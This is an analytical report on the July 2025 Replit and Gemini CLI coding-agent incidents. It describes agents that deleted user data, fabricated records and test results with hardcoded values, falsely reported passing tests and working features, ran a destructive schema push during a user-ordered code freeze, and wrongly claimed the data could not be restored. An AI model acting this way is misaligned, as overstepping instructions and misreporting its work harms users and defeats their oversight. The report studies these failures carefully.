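# What the Replit and Gemini CLI coding agents told users after destroying their data in July 2025

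## The two incidents and the records they left

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files or databases for a user. In July 2025 two such agents, one sold by the American software company Replit and the other made by Google, lost data that their users had not asked them to delete. Each also gave its user false information about the state of that data. The users, an investor and a product manager, were both trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes the code. Both published what the agents had told them.

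Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for people who sell subscription software, began building an app on Replit around July 10. Replit runs in a web browser and supplies the editor, the database and the agent. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin on July 17 calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and counting $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. Within a day he was complaining that the agent invented data and misreported tests. On July 18 he posted that it had deleted the app's entire database during a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. He had given that instruction in words, and no software enforced it. The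 reported loss was 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The agent told him that nobody could restore them, but by July 19 he was posting that the restore had worked.

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, published his account a few days later; the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the date as July 21. He was using Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename a folder of experiments left over from Claude Code, a competing agent, and move the contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent reported that the move was done, but Gupta could not find the new folder, and his files were gone from the old one. Attempts to undo the moves failed. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) describes the lost code as experimental.

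### How a coding agent acts and reports

The model in a coding agent only writes text. When it writes a command, the software around the model runs the command and adds the tool output (the text the command returns, including error messages) to the context. The context is everything the model can read when it writes next: its instructions, the conversation and earlier tool output. The model then writes another command or a message to the user, and the cycle repeats until it stops issuing commands.

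A programmer in the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on the site frontpage, describes a routine case. The model writes code that calls a nonexistent function, the code fails, and the error message goes back to the model, which tries to fix the code. This process depends on the model receiving the error message and using it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a report to a backup drive that is not plugged in. The model writes a copy command, which copies nothing and ends with an error message and an exit code of 1. (An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success.) The model then tells the user that the report is safely backed up. Nothing in the basic cycle checks that statement against the exit code. The model produced both the command and the statement as likely continuations of the text before them, and an announcement of success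 is very likely to follow a request for a copy and a copy command.

The error message may have been in the context and had no effect on what the model wrote, or it may never have reached the model. Users report missing output fairly often. On frontpage, one programmer describes agents that received no sign that a terminal command had failed, and others whose tool output was cut so short that it was useless. Another, working with Claude Sonnet in a code editor, saw tests pass without the output reaching the model, which went on replacing working code. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who watched the agents work, and they mean that a false report of success does not by itself show that the model had received information about the failure.

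An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the software around it. The Stack reports that Lemkin's Replit agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Replit supplied the tools and the database. Mashable names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model in Gupta's session, so Google had built both the model and the software around it.

### One database for testing and live use

Professional developers usually keep at least two databases for an application. They build and test on the development database, which a programmer may empty several times a day, and keep the live data in the production database. Because a command that routinely clears every development table would destroy the live data if it ran on production, developers usually make sure that anything working on the development database cannot reach the production one.

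Replit projects did not have that division in July 2025. The company's own blog, in an announcement listed by PulseAugur, acknowledged that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". A determined customer could get round this. In *Multiple Databases?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one customer recounts that support staff advised setting up a whole second project for production and transferring the code to it with Git, a version-control program. Lemkin's team had no idea that they needed to. They had never imagined, SaaStr wrote afterwards, that the databases for previewing and for development would be one and the same. (Replit's current documentation describes two separate databases.)

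The "production database" in Lemkin's case was the project's only database, so an agent with the access it needed to alter test data could also alter the live data. The Stack thought "production" a grand word for what it called a swiftly created pet project. That is a fair comment on how much was at stake, but it doesn't affect whether the agent's statements were true.

### What the evidence consists of

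The evidence for the Replit incident is mostly what Lemkin chose to share: posts on X, screenshots of his chat with the agent, a video on LinkedIn and SaaStr's later article. The Register wrote that the screenshots appear to be Replit's output, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* hedged in the same way. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. This is a problem because the missing material includes the command that emptied the database, its output, and the text in the agent's context when it answered his questions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, according to Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Neither Masad nor Lemkin is known to have published a complete log.

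The central event is still well supported. Fortune (2025) reported that Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called it unacceptable, though he had commercial reasons to deny it. The evidence for the details is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the figures of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies came from the agent's own account of the damage, as did the explanation that it had "panicked". SaaStr later repeated both. This gives some support to the figures, because SaaStr had the data back by then, but very little to the claim of panic.

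Much of that material is also an elicited confession, an admission that an agent writes after the user has accused it or asked a leading question. Lemkin had already stated the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze in his question, and the agent agreed to all of it. Programmers on frontpage disagreed about how far to trust such answers. One held that a model cannot inspect why it did something and will only play the part of a person explaining himself. Another replied that it can at least reread its context, which the user sometimes cannot see. A third suggested giving a model a made-up context full of things it never did and asking why it did them, and predicted that it would supply reasons. All three can be right, because an elicited confession may be decent evidence of which commands ran, provided they are still in the context, but it is poor evidence of motive.

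Most of the news articles retell the same posts, some of them loosely, so they add less than their number suggests. Gil's headline and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* wrongly report that the agent deleted the company's codebase rather than its database. Gil puts the deletion on day 8 and Tom's Hardware on day 9, apparently because Gil counts from July 11 and Tom's Hardware from July 10. Two articles add material of their own. Fortune has comments from Lemkin, and Fast Company billed its piece as an exclusive on Masad's side of the story.

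Gupta left a better record. He reported the incident on the GitHub page where Gemini CLI users report bugs and attached a text file, described as the "full powershell conversation" (PowerShell is a Windows command-line program). The AI Incident Database gives the file's location but calls the log "purported", and ITPro later described the GitHub post as deleted. Mashable checked the authorship as far as it could by writing to an X profile that matched the GitHub account and getting confirmation.

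Even a complete transcript like this records only what appeared on Gupta's screen, and Gemini CLI may have passed the model more or less information than that. One reader on frontpage doubted that the commands had run as displayed, reasoning that so many moves should have left something at the destination.

Gupta also published an analysis of what had gone wrong. He warned that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that the analysis was "written with the help of AI". His warning applies only to the analysis, not to the transcript. Several readers disputed what the analysis says about Windows, so it is best read as a hypothesis about what happened to the files.

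### Four questions, and three kinds of falsehood

To judge each of the agents' statements, we need to know what the agent said, what was true at the time, what evidence was in its context when it wrote, and what it could have checked first. In the backup drive example, the agent said the report was backed up when it was not. Its context contained an error message, or perhaps no evidence at all. The agent could have found out with one more command, listing the files on the drive.

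The records are better evidence for some of these questions than for others. Screenshots are enough to establish what the agents wrote. Whether it was true usually became clear later, from the restored database or the missing folder. What an agent could have checked depends more on the product than on the session, so the answer is often in the documentation. The contents of the agent's context are the hardest to establish. The Gemini CLI transcript gives a fair idea of them, but for Replit they mostly have to be inferred.

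The contents of the agent's context help determine what kind of falsehood a statement was. A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever produced it. A confabulation, often called a hallucination, is a plausible false statement produced without evidence for it and without any aim to mislead. A lie is a statement made to mislead by a speaker who in some form holds the information that it is untrue. If the error message never reached the context, the agent's claim about the backup was a confabulation. If the message was there and the model wrote as though it were not, the claim contradicted the agent's own evidence, but inattention would explain that as well as deceit would. Calling the claim a lie would require further evidence, such as written reasoning, that the agent had registered the failure and made the claim to keep the user from learning of it.

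Some people would rule out that last possibility in advance. One reader on frontpage argued that lying needs intent, that intent needs goals, mental states and consciousness, and that language models have none of these. Another replied that models can have objectives, that false statements can serve those objectives, and that "lying" is a good word for this. The definition above requires an aim and a representation but not consciousness, so the answer depends on the evidence in each case.

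The people closest to the Replit incident used words like "lie" and "deception" loosely. SaaStr's article puts "lied" in quotation marks in its first paragraph, then says the agent "attempted to conceal" the deletion, and later categorizes the whole problem as "AI Deception and Hallucination". Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie", again in quotation marks, and that this was as much a feature as a bug. Fortune reported that he thought the agent might have made up its claim that the data was beyond recovery, or might not have known the options.

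## What the Replit agent said about tests and data before the deletion

Lemkin began complaining of false reports about five days before the deletion. He complained about people who did not exist, an algorithm that only looked as if it worked, and test results that the agent had made up. The word "lie" fits these reports better than it fits most of the agent's later statements, because here the agent was describing code and data that it had written itself.

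### July 10 to 18

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) gives the fullest day-by-day account, based on Lemkin's posts on X. Lemkin started on July 10 and expected to need 30 days to get close to a release. By July 12 he was spending about 80% of his time testing the app by clicking around and looking for faults. He does not write code and changed the app only by instructing the agent, so he depended on it to tell him whether the parts he could not see were working. In a July 12 blog post quoted by The Register, he praised Replit for doing its own quality checks, "at least partially with some help from you".

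On July 13 the app stopped working, and Lemkin kept fixing the same faults. According to Rebholz, the agent began adding fake people to the database that day to get past problems. It was also overwriting the database "without asking". Gil adds fake reports and a substitute algorithm, all "by day four", which is July 13 or 14 depending on which day counts as the first. Lemkin's mood recovered on July 14 until he noticed more made-up data, which he called "lying". The next day he began isolating each day's changes to protect his progress. On July 16 the agent admitted to making up test results.

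Lemkin posted on July 17 that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and, worst of all in his view, had lied about a unit test (a small automatic check that one part of a program works as intended). He had the agent write an apology. On July 18 he reported the deletion and, in the same thread, another false claim about unit tests.

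Some of these dates may be off by a day. TechTarget dates the "deceptive all day" post to July 17, while The Register dates it to July 18. X displays dates in the reader's time zone, so an evening post from California shows the next day's date in Europe or Australia, which may explain the difference. Both outlets place the post before the news of the deletion.

Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4 by the time of the deletion because of cost and performance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the German technology news site heise. Which model wrote which false report is unknown.

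### The invented people and the substitute algorithm

Programmers often fill a development database with made-up records, such as contacts to display while building a contacts page, and clear them out later. An agent trained on a lot of such code could easily do the same without being asked. But Lemkin's project had only one database, so the invented people were mixed in with the real ones. According to Gil, the problem was worse, because the agent was overwriting the real database with fake entries.

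Lemkin was clear that the people did not exist, but it is much less clear what the agent told him about them. No message quoted in the press shows the agent calling them real. He may have opened the app, seen a full list and assumed they were. The commands that created the records would have been in the agent's context, at least for a while, so it would not have needed to check anything to know they were invented. Presenting them as SaaStr's contacts would therefore have contradicted its own evidence. If it said nothing about them, it failed to label test data, which is a real fault, especially with a customer who can't read the code, but is different from making a false statement.

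The substitute algorithm raises the same difficulty. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, written later, Lemkin describes the app as a matchmaking platform for founders and VPs. He says its matching algorithm was too complex to debug, and he couldn't trust it even when it seemed to work. Such an algorithm uses two people's records to score how well they suit each other. A substitute could return random scores, or the same few pairs every time, and the page would still show plausible matches. No one has described in any detail what Lemkin's substitute did.

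Programmers also write stand-ins like this, called stubs, so they can build the rest of an application before the hard part is finished. A stub misleads when its author reports that the real thing is running, or lets a user think so. Gil writes that the agent created the algorithm "to make the system appear functional", which is a claim about purpose and presumably Lemkin's reading of what he found. The agent had written the algorithm, so its context at the time included the fact that it was a stand-in. Later, the agent could have opened the project's files to see which algorithm the app was using.

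### What a hardcoded value does to a test

The test results are easier to judge. A hardcoded value is one that somebody has typed into the code in place of a value that the program should work out. Suppose an app needs a function that counts the contacts in a given city. The unit test hands the function a list of five contacts, two of whom live in Chicago, asks for the number in Chicago, and passes if the answer is 2. A working function goes through the list and adds one for each match. Now suppose that the function keeps failing, and the agent replaces it with this:

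```
def count_contacts(contacts, city):
    return 2
```

The function returns 2 without reading the list, and the test passes. It would also return 2 for Boston, an empty list or a database of 1,206 executives. Passing a test is evidence that code works only if broken code would probably have failed it. This test passes whether or not the app can count, so passing it isn't evidence that the app can.

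In this example, "the test passed" is true but misleading, because the user takes it to mean that the counting works. The agent could also hardcode the results with a script that prints "12 of 12 tests passed" without running any tests, and then the report would be false. Or it could feed the test made-up records. That is normal in a unit test, but it defeats the purpose of a test meant to show whether the app can handle the customer's real data.

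According to Rebholz's summary of the July 16 admission, the agent made up test results "with hardcoded data" instead of using the data the test needed. This could mean that it invented the results or the inputs. In either case, Lemkin couldn't learn from the agent's report how his app handled real records. The evidence is mainly the agent's own admission, but anyone with access to the project could have checked that admission against the code, and it fits with the app continuing to break after the agent had supposedly fixed it.

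If the agent writes a fixed value such as "return 2", runs the test and reports success in one stretch of work, the evidence against its report is still in its context, shortly before the report itself. The line stays there until the session grows so long that the software drops or condenses the older parts. A mistaken belief about what Replit's platform can do is different, because the model may have had no information about the platform beyond its training.

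Inattention could still explain such a report, as in the backup drive example, but missing information couldn't if the report came soon after the edit. If hours had passed, or Lemkin had opened a new chat, the fixed value may no longer have been in the agent's context. The agent could then have found it again with one command to open the file.

Lemkin's theory of why this happened, which he told the 20VC podcast according to SaaStr, is that Claude tries when asked to do something once, begins to cheat when asked twice, and "makes stuff up" when asked three times. He advised starting a new chat after the third request. This is a rule of thumb from ten days of use, and SaaStr asserts that Anthropic's own papers document the behaviour without naming one. The theory does fit July 13, when Lemkin kept returning to the same faults. After several failed repairs, a fixed value is the one change that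 is sure to make the test pass. Lemkin also corrected his own use of the word "lies", saying that the model "speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up", which fairly describes the counting function above.

### The unit tests and the performance report

Lemkin seems to have caught the agent misreporting unit tests at least twice. One occasion prompted his July 17 post. He described the other in his July 18 thread, which Athrappully (2025) quotes in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*: "It lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed." Lemkin wrote that he caught it when the app's batch processing (a job that handles many records in one run) failed and he pushed the agent to explain why.

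The failed job gave Lemkin good reason to be suspicious, but it did not show that the tests had failed. Unit tests check individual parts of the code, and they can all pass while a larger job fails for a reason none of them covers. An empty database would also stop a batch job, however good the code was. So Lemkin's conclusion that the claim was false probably rested on a confession he elicited by pushing the agent.

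The claim either contradicted the agent's evidence or was invented without any, depending on whether the agent had run the tests. The agent could in principle have run them again and read the exit code, but even that was risky in this project. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

It is unclear whether the agent made the July 18 claim before or after the deletion. If it reported passing tests after emptying the database, that report would have helped keep Lemkin from learning of the loss, regardless of why the agent made it. The July 17 report could not have done so because it came before the deletion.

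heise describes one more false report, on the performance of the system, which stated that almost everything was working. The site gives no date but places it before the deletion. A report like this is very easy to generate, since a list of components with a tick beside each looks the same whether or not anyone has tested them. The agent could have tried each component in turn. Whether it had tried any of them, and what came back, is unknown, so there is no telling if the report went against its evidence or was written without any. The cost to Lemkin is clearer. In SaaStr's guide he says that he wasted "countless hours" because he believed the agent when it said that features were working perfectly.

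### The apology email

Tom's Hardware dates the apology to July 17, day 8 of the experiment, and says that the agent wrote it at Lemkin's request. According to Athrappully, it went to the team at Replit. Lemkin had not yet found the empty database by that date, so the apology was for the fake data and the test reports. He posted that the letter was "full of half truths, too" and "hid the worst facts". He called it the first apology letter, so there was probably a second.

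This is the hardest of the statements to assess because the press reports that mention the letter don't reproduce it. Lemkin had watched the week's events and could tell when something was missing, but "hid" is an inference about why. A letter covering days of work has to leave most of it out, and apology letters tend to describe the fault in general terms. Some of what Lemkin thought worst may also have dropped out of the agent's context by then, though the agent could have checked the project's files and saved checkpoints before writing. Showing that it left out the damaging facts on purpose would require comparing the letter with the conversation that came before it.

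### When the agent invented the 4,000 people

The popular version of the story describes the fake users as a cover-up. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the agent wiped the database and then tried to hide the damage by inventing about 4,000 user accounts. Audience Intelligence, another retelling, says the agent replaced the deleted records with 4,000 fake profiles. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the incident.

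This version seems to come from the headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), first published on July 21. The full headline ends with "and lies to cover its tracks", which reads as if the events happened in that order. The article itself does not say they did. It says the agent used fake data to conceal "bugs and issues", which Lemkin had already complained about on July 17.

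The figure of 4,000 came from Lemkin, in a LinkedIn video. The Register lists the fictional people among the "other errors" he described there but gives no date for them. The video can be dated fairly well from his other remarks in it. Cybernews quotes him as saying that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours, that the agent had been lying to him all weekend, and that "it finally admitted it lied on purpose". According to SaaStr's write-up, he said nearly the same things as a guest on a 20VC podcast episode, *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025). The episode is dated July 17, and a listing of 20VC's YouTube video gives the time of posting as 13:59 UTC, just before 7 a.m. in California. Lemkin reported the deletion on July 18.

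The LinkedIn video therefore looks like a clip from the podcast, or at least something Lemkin recorded in the same few days. The weekend he complained about would be July 12 and 13, which matches Rebholz's date for the first fake people. Audience Intelligence takes Lemkin's remark that "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed" from 20VC, which also supports this, though it conflicts with Audience Intelligence's own account.

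Audience Intelligence does not say which podcast episode it is quoting, and Lemkin was on again the following week, in an episode that 20VC released on July 24. The figure of 4,000 users cannot have come from that later episode, because Cybernews had already included it in its first report on July 21. SaaStr's undated write-up mentions that the AI deleted Lemkin's entire database. Either SaaStr wrote or revised that page after July 18, or the phrase refers to the overwriting of the previous weekend. No source explicitly links the 4,000 records to July 13, so the date is an inference, though I would need some contrary evidence to doubt it.

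 The state of the database on July 18 points the same way.

Lemkin found the database empty that day, which it would not have been if the agent had filled it with 4,000 replacement profiles. In its list of what went wrong, SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but does not mention invented people. According to the available evidence, the agent made up the 4,000 people during the first weekend, while it was failing to get the app to work, and deleted the database several days later.

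Later accounts also changed what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. The Register quotes them from the LinkedIn video, where he links them to "a weekend of vibe hacking". SaaStr later linked them to the code freeze, and Leo's Lightbulbs described them as eleven orders not to touch production. If the video predates the deletion, the warnings were about something earlier. Cybernews connects them with unrequested changes to the code, while The Register quotes them right after mentioning the fictional people. If they did concern made-up data, the agent was inventing people against repeated instructions, and it is much harder to call those people harmless placeholders.

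### "Lazy and deceptive" and "lied on purpose"

Rebholz dates the agent's description of itself as "lazy and deceptive" to July 16. Gil dates it to day 7, which is also July 16 if day 1 was July 10. The description came with the admission about hardcoded test data. Gil adds that the agent apologized for doing what it had been "explicitly" told not to do. Neither account includes the question Lemkin had asked.

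"Lied on purpose" is Lemkin's paraphrase, and the agent's exact words are unknown. He must have said it between Monday, July 14, and the morning of July 17. The earlier date is when a company sale discussed on the podcast was completed. In the same conversation he mentioned spending $600 in six days, which suggests July 15 or 16. He may have been talking about the "lazy and deceptive" message or an earlier one.

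What prompted either admission is unknown. Lemkin was already calling the agent's behaviour lying in his posts of July 14. If he also used the word in the chat, the accusation was in the agent's context when it answered. His "finally" suggests that he had asked more than once. He also recalled on the podcast a week later that the agent had used the passive voice about what it had done, so its first answers may have been much vaguer than the ones he quoted.

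## What the Replit agent said about the empty database

On July 18, the agent at first named no cause for the missing data. Within a few messages its answers became very specific, and it ended by scoring its own conduct out of 100. Some of the detail came only after Lemkin told the agent what he thought it had done, so the order of the messages affects how much weight each one deserves as evidence.

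### The order of the messages

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* has the fullest selection from Lemkin's screenshots. The agent first told him that the system had worked when he last logged in but the database now appeared empty, which suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The Register reports that Lemkin posted a screenshot and promised "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

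The agent then wrote that it understood the user was "not okay with me making database changes without permission", according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025). It admitted breaking two rules in replit.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. One was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the other required it to show every proposed change first. According to heise, the agent also admitted running `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty".

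Heise reports that the agent fully confessed after this, when questioned further. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ..." The agent said yes and repeated the question as a statement, adding only that the freeze had been "active". It then gave a list headed "how this happened", described the damage and explained why the catastrophe was worse than first thought. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity, it answered 95 out of 100.

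If heise has the order right, the agent named the command before Lemkin asked the leading question. His "So" also suggests he was drawing a conclusion from something the agent had just written. Nothing he is known to have written mentions `db:push`, so the command is one of the better-supported parts of the confession. But he had probably made some accusation by then, because the agent's "I understand you're not okay with" reads like a reply to a missing complaint.

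### Checking the confession

The agent was right about the main point, that it had deleted data, which Masad confirmed on July 20. He was in a position to check, although the only evidence his post mentioned was Lemkin's own post. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and would have found out that "it was wrong". He probably meant that the loss was not final, rather than that nothing had been deleted, since heise reports him saying that real data had gone.

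The screenshots also show that the agent said it had deleted the database, or the data in it. Every message that the press quotes directly describes the deletion this way. PC Gamer mentions "production files" once, but those are the magazine's words, not the agent's. A command for updating a database would not normally delete an app's source code, and Lemkin was back at work on the project the same day. The outlets that wrote "codebase" may have been thinking of the code freeze.

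The agent's claim about "months" of work is harder to check. If the agent meant the app, the claim is false, because the app was about nine days old and heise puts Lemkin's loss at around 100 hours of work. The agent may have meant the contacts instead. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the 1,206 executive records as "months of authentic SaaStr data curation", and SaaStr could well have spent months collecting them. But the phrase sounds like the agent, which called the lost data "your authentic SaaStr professional network" in a message that Athrappully quotes. If Slashdot took its description from another of the agent's messages, it isn't independent evidence for the claim.

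The agent was mostly wrong about the consequences. According to PC Gamer, it said that business operations were "completely down", that users could not reach the platform and that all personal data was permanently lost. The data was back by the next day. Lemkin called the project a demo app, according to heise, and he estimated that it was still weeks from release, so it probably had no customers who could lose access. The agent was partly right when it said that this "wasn't just a development database", because the project's only database was used for development but also held the real records.

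None of the quoted messages shows the agent checking whether anyone was using the app. Its description went from "appears empty" to "catastrophic beyond measure" with no sign of new evidence, only of Lemkin's growing anger. One Hackaday reader, in an exchange about using language models for creative writing, said this can happen because a model rereads its own praise or criticism, uses it as a guide to what should come next, and escalates until someone redirects it.

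The same reading applies to the 95. As far as is known, Lemkin didn't say what 0 or 100 would mean, and by then the agent's context included several paragraphs it had written about disaster. A high score is defensible for the conduct, since running a destructive command against written instructions is about as bad as a coding agent's mistakes get. But 95 is far too high for the outcome, which was a recoverable loss in a demo app.

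### The freeze

The agent's account of the instructions it had broken was better supported, because it quoted them from replit.md, where Lemkin could check them. It is less clear when the freeze began. Lemkin and the agent had spent July 17 rewriting the app's main pages, which they could hardly have done under a total freeze. In the Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he tells the agent to freeze the code and later returns to find the records gone. He may therefore have given or repeated the order at the end of the day.

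However, the agent also told Lemkin that "you had protection in place specifically to prevent this", and elsewhere called it a "protection freeze". Lemkin had only given the agent an instruction, and he already knew that such instructions were unreliable. In posts copied in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he complained that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes" and that he couldn't get one to hold "for more than a chat or two". The agent made its own offence sound worse, and Lemkin's position sound safer than it had been, by describing his instruction as a safeguard.

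The eleven warnings in capital letters have little bearing on this exchange, because no quoted part of the confession mentions them.

### What a schema push does

What `npm run db:push` does depends on the project. npm is a standard tool for JavaScript projects, and `npm run` followed by a name runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under that name. The name `db:push` usually stands for a schema push. A guide on the documentation site Mintlify uses it that way for Drizzle, a library that connects JavaScript programs to databases. Replit now uses Drizzle's tool to update production databases when customers publish their apps, according to Replit's *Development and production*. Lemkin's script probably called Drizzle too, but nobody has reported what was in it.

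A schema describes a database's tables and columns, without the records in them. The project's code contains a schema, and the database has its own structure. A push changes the database's structure to match the schema in the code. Drizzle says its tool reads the schemas from the database and the code, compares them and generates the statements needed to remove the differences.

What happens to the records depends on those differences. Suppose the database has a table of 1,206 executives, and a programmer adds a city column to the schema in the code. The push generates this:

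```
ALTER TABLE executives ADD COLUMN city text;
```

All 1,206 records survive, each with a blank city. Now suppose that someone has reorganized the code so that it describes a table called contacts and no longer mentions executives. Unless the tool learns that this is only a new name, it generates something like this:

```
DROP TABLE executives;
CREATE TABLE contacts (name text, company text);
```

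The first line deletes the old table with everything in it, and the second creates an empty one. Similarly, the agent told Lemkin that its command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. A push can do that, but only if the table definitions in the code differ from those in the database, regardless of how many records there are. Rewriting the main pages on July 17 could easily have introduced a difference.

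Drizzle's tool normally asks before it destroys data. One programmer who saw this prompt posted a question titled *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*. The warnings can become routine. Another programmer, who posted *push keeps wanting to truncate my existing table data*, had left a note in the schema file about something to do before every push, "else it will DELETE ALL DATA IN THESE TABLES". (Truncating a table deletes its records but keeps its structure.) With the "force" option, the tool accepts all data-loss statements without asking.

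According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, the agent also said it had assumed the push would be safe. If the script used the force option, the agent may have had no warning, and the assumption was an ordinary mistake. If the tool asked for confirmation, something had to answer yes, and the agent would have had a plain warning in its context by then. The script and the command's output would show which happened.

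### Empty before the push, or after?

The agent said it saw empty query results, panicked and ran the command that emptied the database. But if the database was already empty, the command had no records to destroy.

One way out is that the queries came back empty while the data was still there. A query that asks for executives marked "active" returns nothing if every record says "Active". A newly rewritten page might look in the wrong table. In that case the agent's account could be correct in both order and cause, and its error was to take "no results" for "no data". It could have tested that with a harmless query:

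```
SELECT count(*) FROM executives;
```

An answer of 1,206 would have told it that the fault was in the page.

Alternatively, something else may have removed the tables before the push, such as an earlier unrequested overwrite or a unit test that deleted the database as it ran. The push would then have recreated them empty, because the code still described them. The database would look the same as if the push had dropped the tables, so an agent with the push in its context could easily blame the wrong command. Masad's statement fits this version too, since he confirmed that the agent deleted the data but did not name the command.

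The agent may also have pushed first and found the empty tables afterwards, the reverse of the order it gave. In that case, the empty queries can't explain the push, and the agent invented both the panic and the reason for it.

The word "panicked" does not help to choose between these. The agent gave that motive in an elicited confession, and people who delete databases often say they panicked. The agent also said it assumed the push was safe. That assumption is a judgment, even if a bad one, so it fits poorly with the agent's claim to have "panicked instead of thinking".

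The agent may also have run the push without panicking, because the database didn't behave as the code expected and a push is the usual way to bring the two into line. Prisma, which makes a similar library, warns about this habit in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. Push commands are meant for development, but to an agent they look like "a fine way to update a running production database". Prisma admits that older versions of its own software suggested a reset command whenever they couldn't handle the state of the database, and that people and later agents followed the suggestion. If the Replit agent wrote a line of explanation just before running the push, as coding agents often do, that line would be much better evidence of its reasons than anything it wrote to Lemkin afterwards. A timestamped log of the database's statements would show the order of events.

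### Evasion or ignorance

Lemkin thought the agent's opening message was an attempt to conceal what it had done. "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it", he wrote in the thread that Athrappully quotes. Whether he was right depends largely on whether the destructive command was in the agent's context when it told him that "something happened".

Lemkin certainly took a break from the work. His thread describes him and the agent improving the app until the end of July 17, "And then — it deleted our production database". He posted about his "last session", and Masad says he saw the complaint on Friday morning, July 18. So the deletion probably happened late on Thursday or overnight, and the agent was answering a user who had been away.

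Lemkin's time away would not necessarily have cleared the agent's context. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation as listing "AI conversation context" among what a rollback reverts, which implies that Replit stored the conversation with the project. But Lemkin used several chats, and if he opened a new one when he came back, the agent may have had only the standing instructions and an empty database to go on. In that case, "Something happened between then and now" would have fairly described what it knew.

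If Lemkin continued in the old chat, the command was probably still in the agent's context, unless the software had dropped or condensed that part. In that case, the agent left out the most relevant fact it had when it said only that "something" had cleared the data. The omission could be evasion or inattention, because a model asked why an app is broken may describe the current state of the database without connecting it to a much earlier command. The agent did tell Lemkin that the data was gone, which counts somewhat against evasion, though he would soon have found out from the broken app.

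The agent could name the command shortly afterwards. This only somewhat favours the old chat, because the agent might have searched the project's files or logs in between.

A third possibility is that the message was true. The agent wrote that the database "appears empty", and later that it had panicked on seeing that the database "appeared empty". Both phrases may describe the same moment. If so, the agent found the database empty when Lemkin returned and ran the push to try to repair it, and what had emptied it remains unknown. This fits the wording well, but it would mean the confession was wrong about the one command the agent named in it, and no independent evidence supports this explanation.

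Even an agent in a new chat could have given a better answer than "something happened". It could have searched the project's recent activity for commands that touched the database, and might have found the push, or whatever preceded it, before Lemkin accused it of anything.

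## The Replit agent's claim that the data could not be restored

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. This claim could have harmed him more than any of its other false statements, because a user who believes it has no reason to try to restore the data.

The press coverage doesn't quote the agent's exact words, but LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's summary of them. According to that summary, the agent said that Replit's built-in rollback "did not support database rollbacks" and that recovery was impossible in this case because the agent had "destroyed all database versions". SaaStr later combined the two claims, but they need different evidence. Anyone could check the first against Replit's documentation, while checking the second meant looking for stored versions of one customer's database. The claims are also hard to reconcile,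 because a system that never saved databases would have had no versions to destroy.

Both claims were false. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote. The Register dates that post to July 19, while LatestLY's copy is dated July 18, probably again because of time zones. The data was therefore missing for little more than a day, perhaps less.

Some of the press accepted the agent's claim. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was "no way to reverse the operation" and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed it. The article attributes its other details to Lemkin's screenshots, so these "logs" were probably the agent's messages to him. If so, they were not independent confirmation of the claim.

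### How a rollback worked in July 2025

At the time, Replit rented its customers' databases from Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases. Neon keeps a history of changes to each database, so it can restore a database to an earlier state. Replit's *Secure vibe coding made simple*, a blog post from before the incident, advertised "7-day database version history" as a way to recover quickly from mistakes.

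That history was separate from the history of the code until Replit joined them two months before Lemkin lost his data. In its release notes, *May 16, 2025* (2025), Replit announced "time travel" through a project's history and suggested using it to "recover from missteps". Soto (2025) explains in *Replit App History*, a post on Neon's blog, that each checkpoint now covered the state of the database as well as the code. Either the user or the agent could create a checkpoint, for example after finishing a feature.

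A user could preview a checkpoint before deciding whether to return to it:

1. Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of the checkpoint. A branch is a second version of the database that starts from a chosen moment. Neon didn't have to copy all the data to make one, because the branch pointed to the old data and stored only what changed afterwards.
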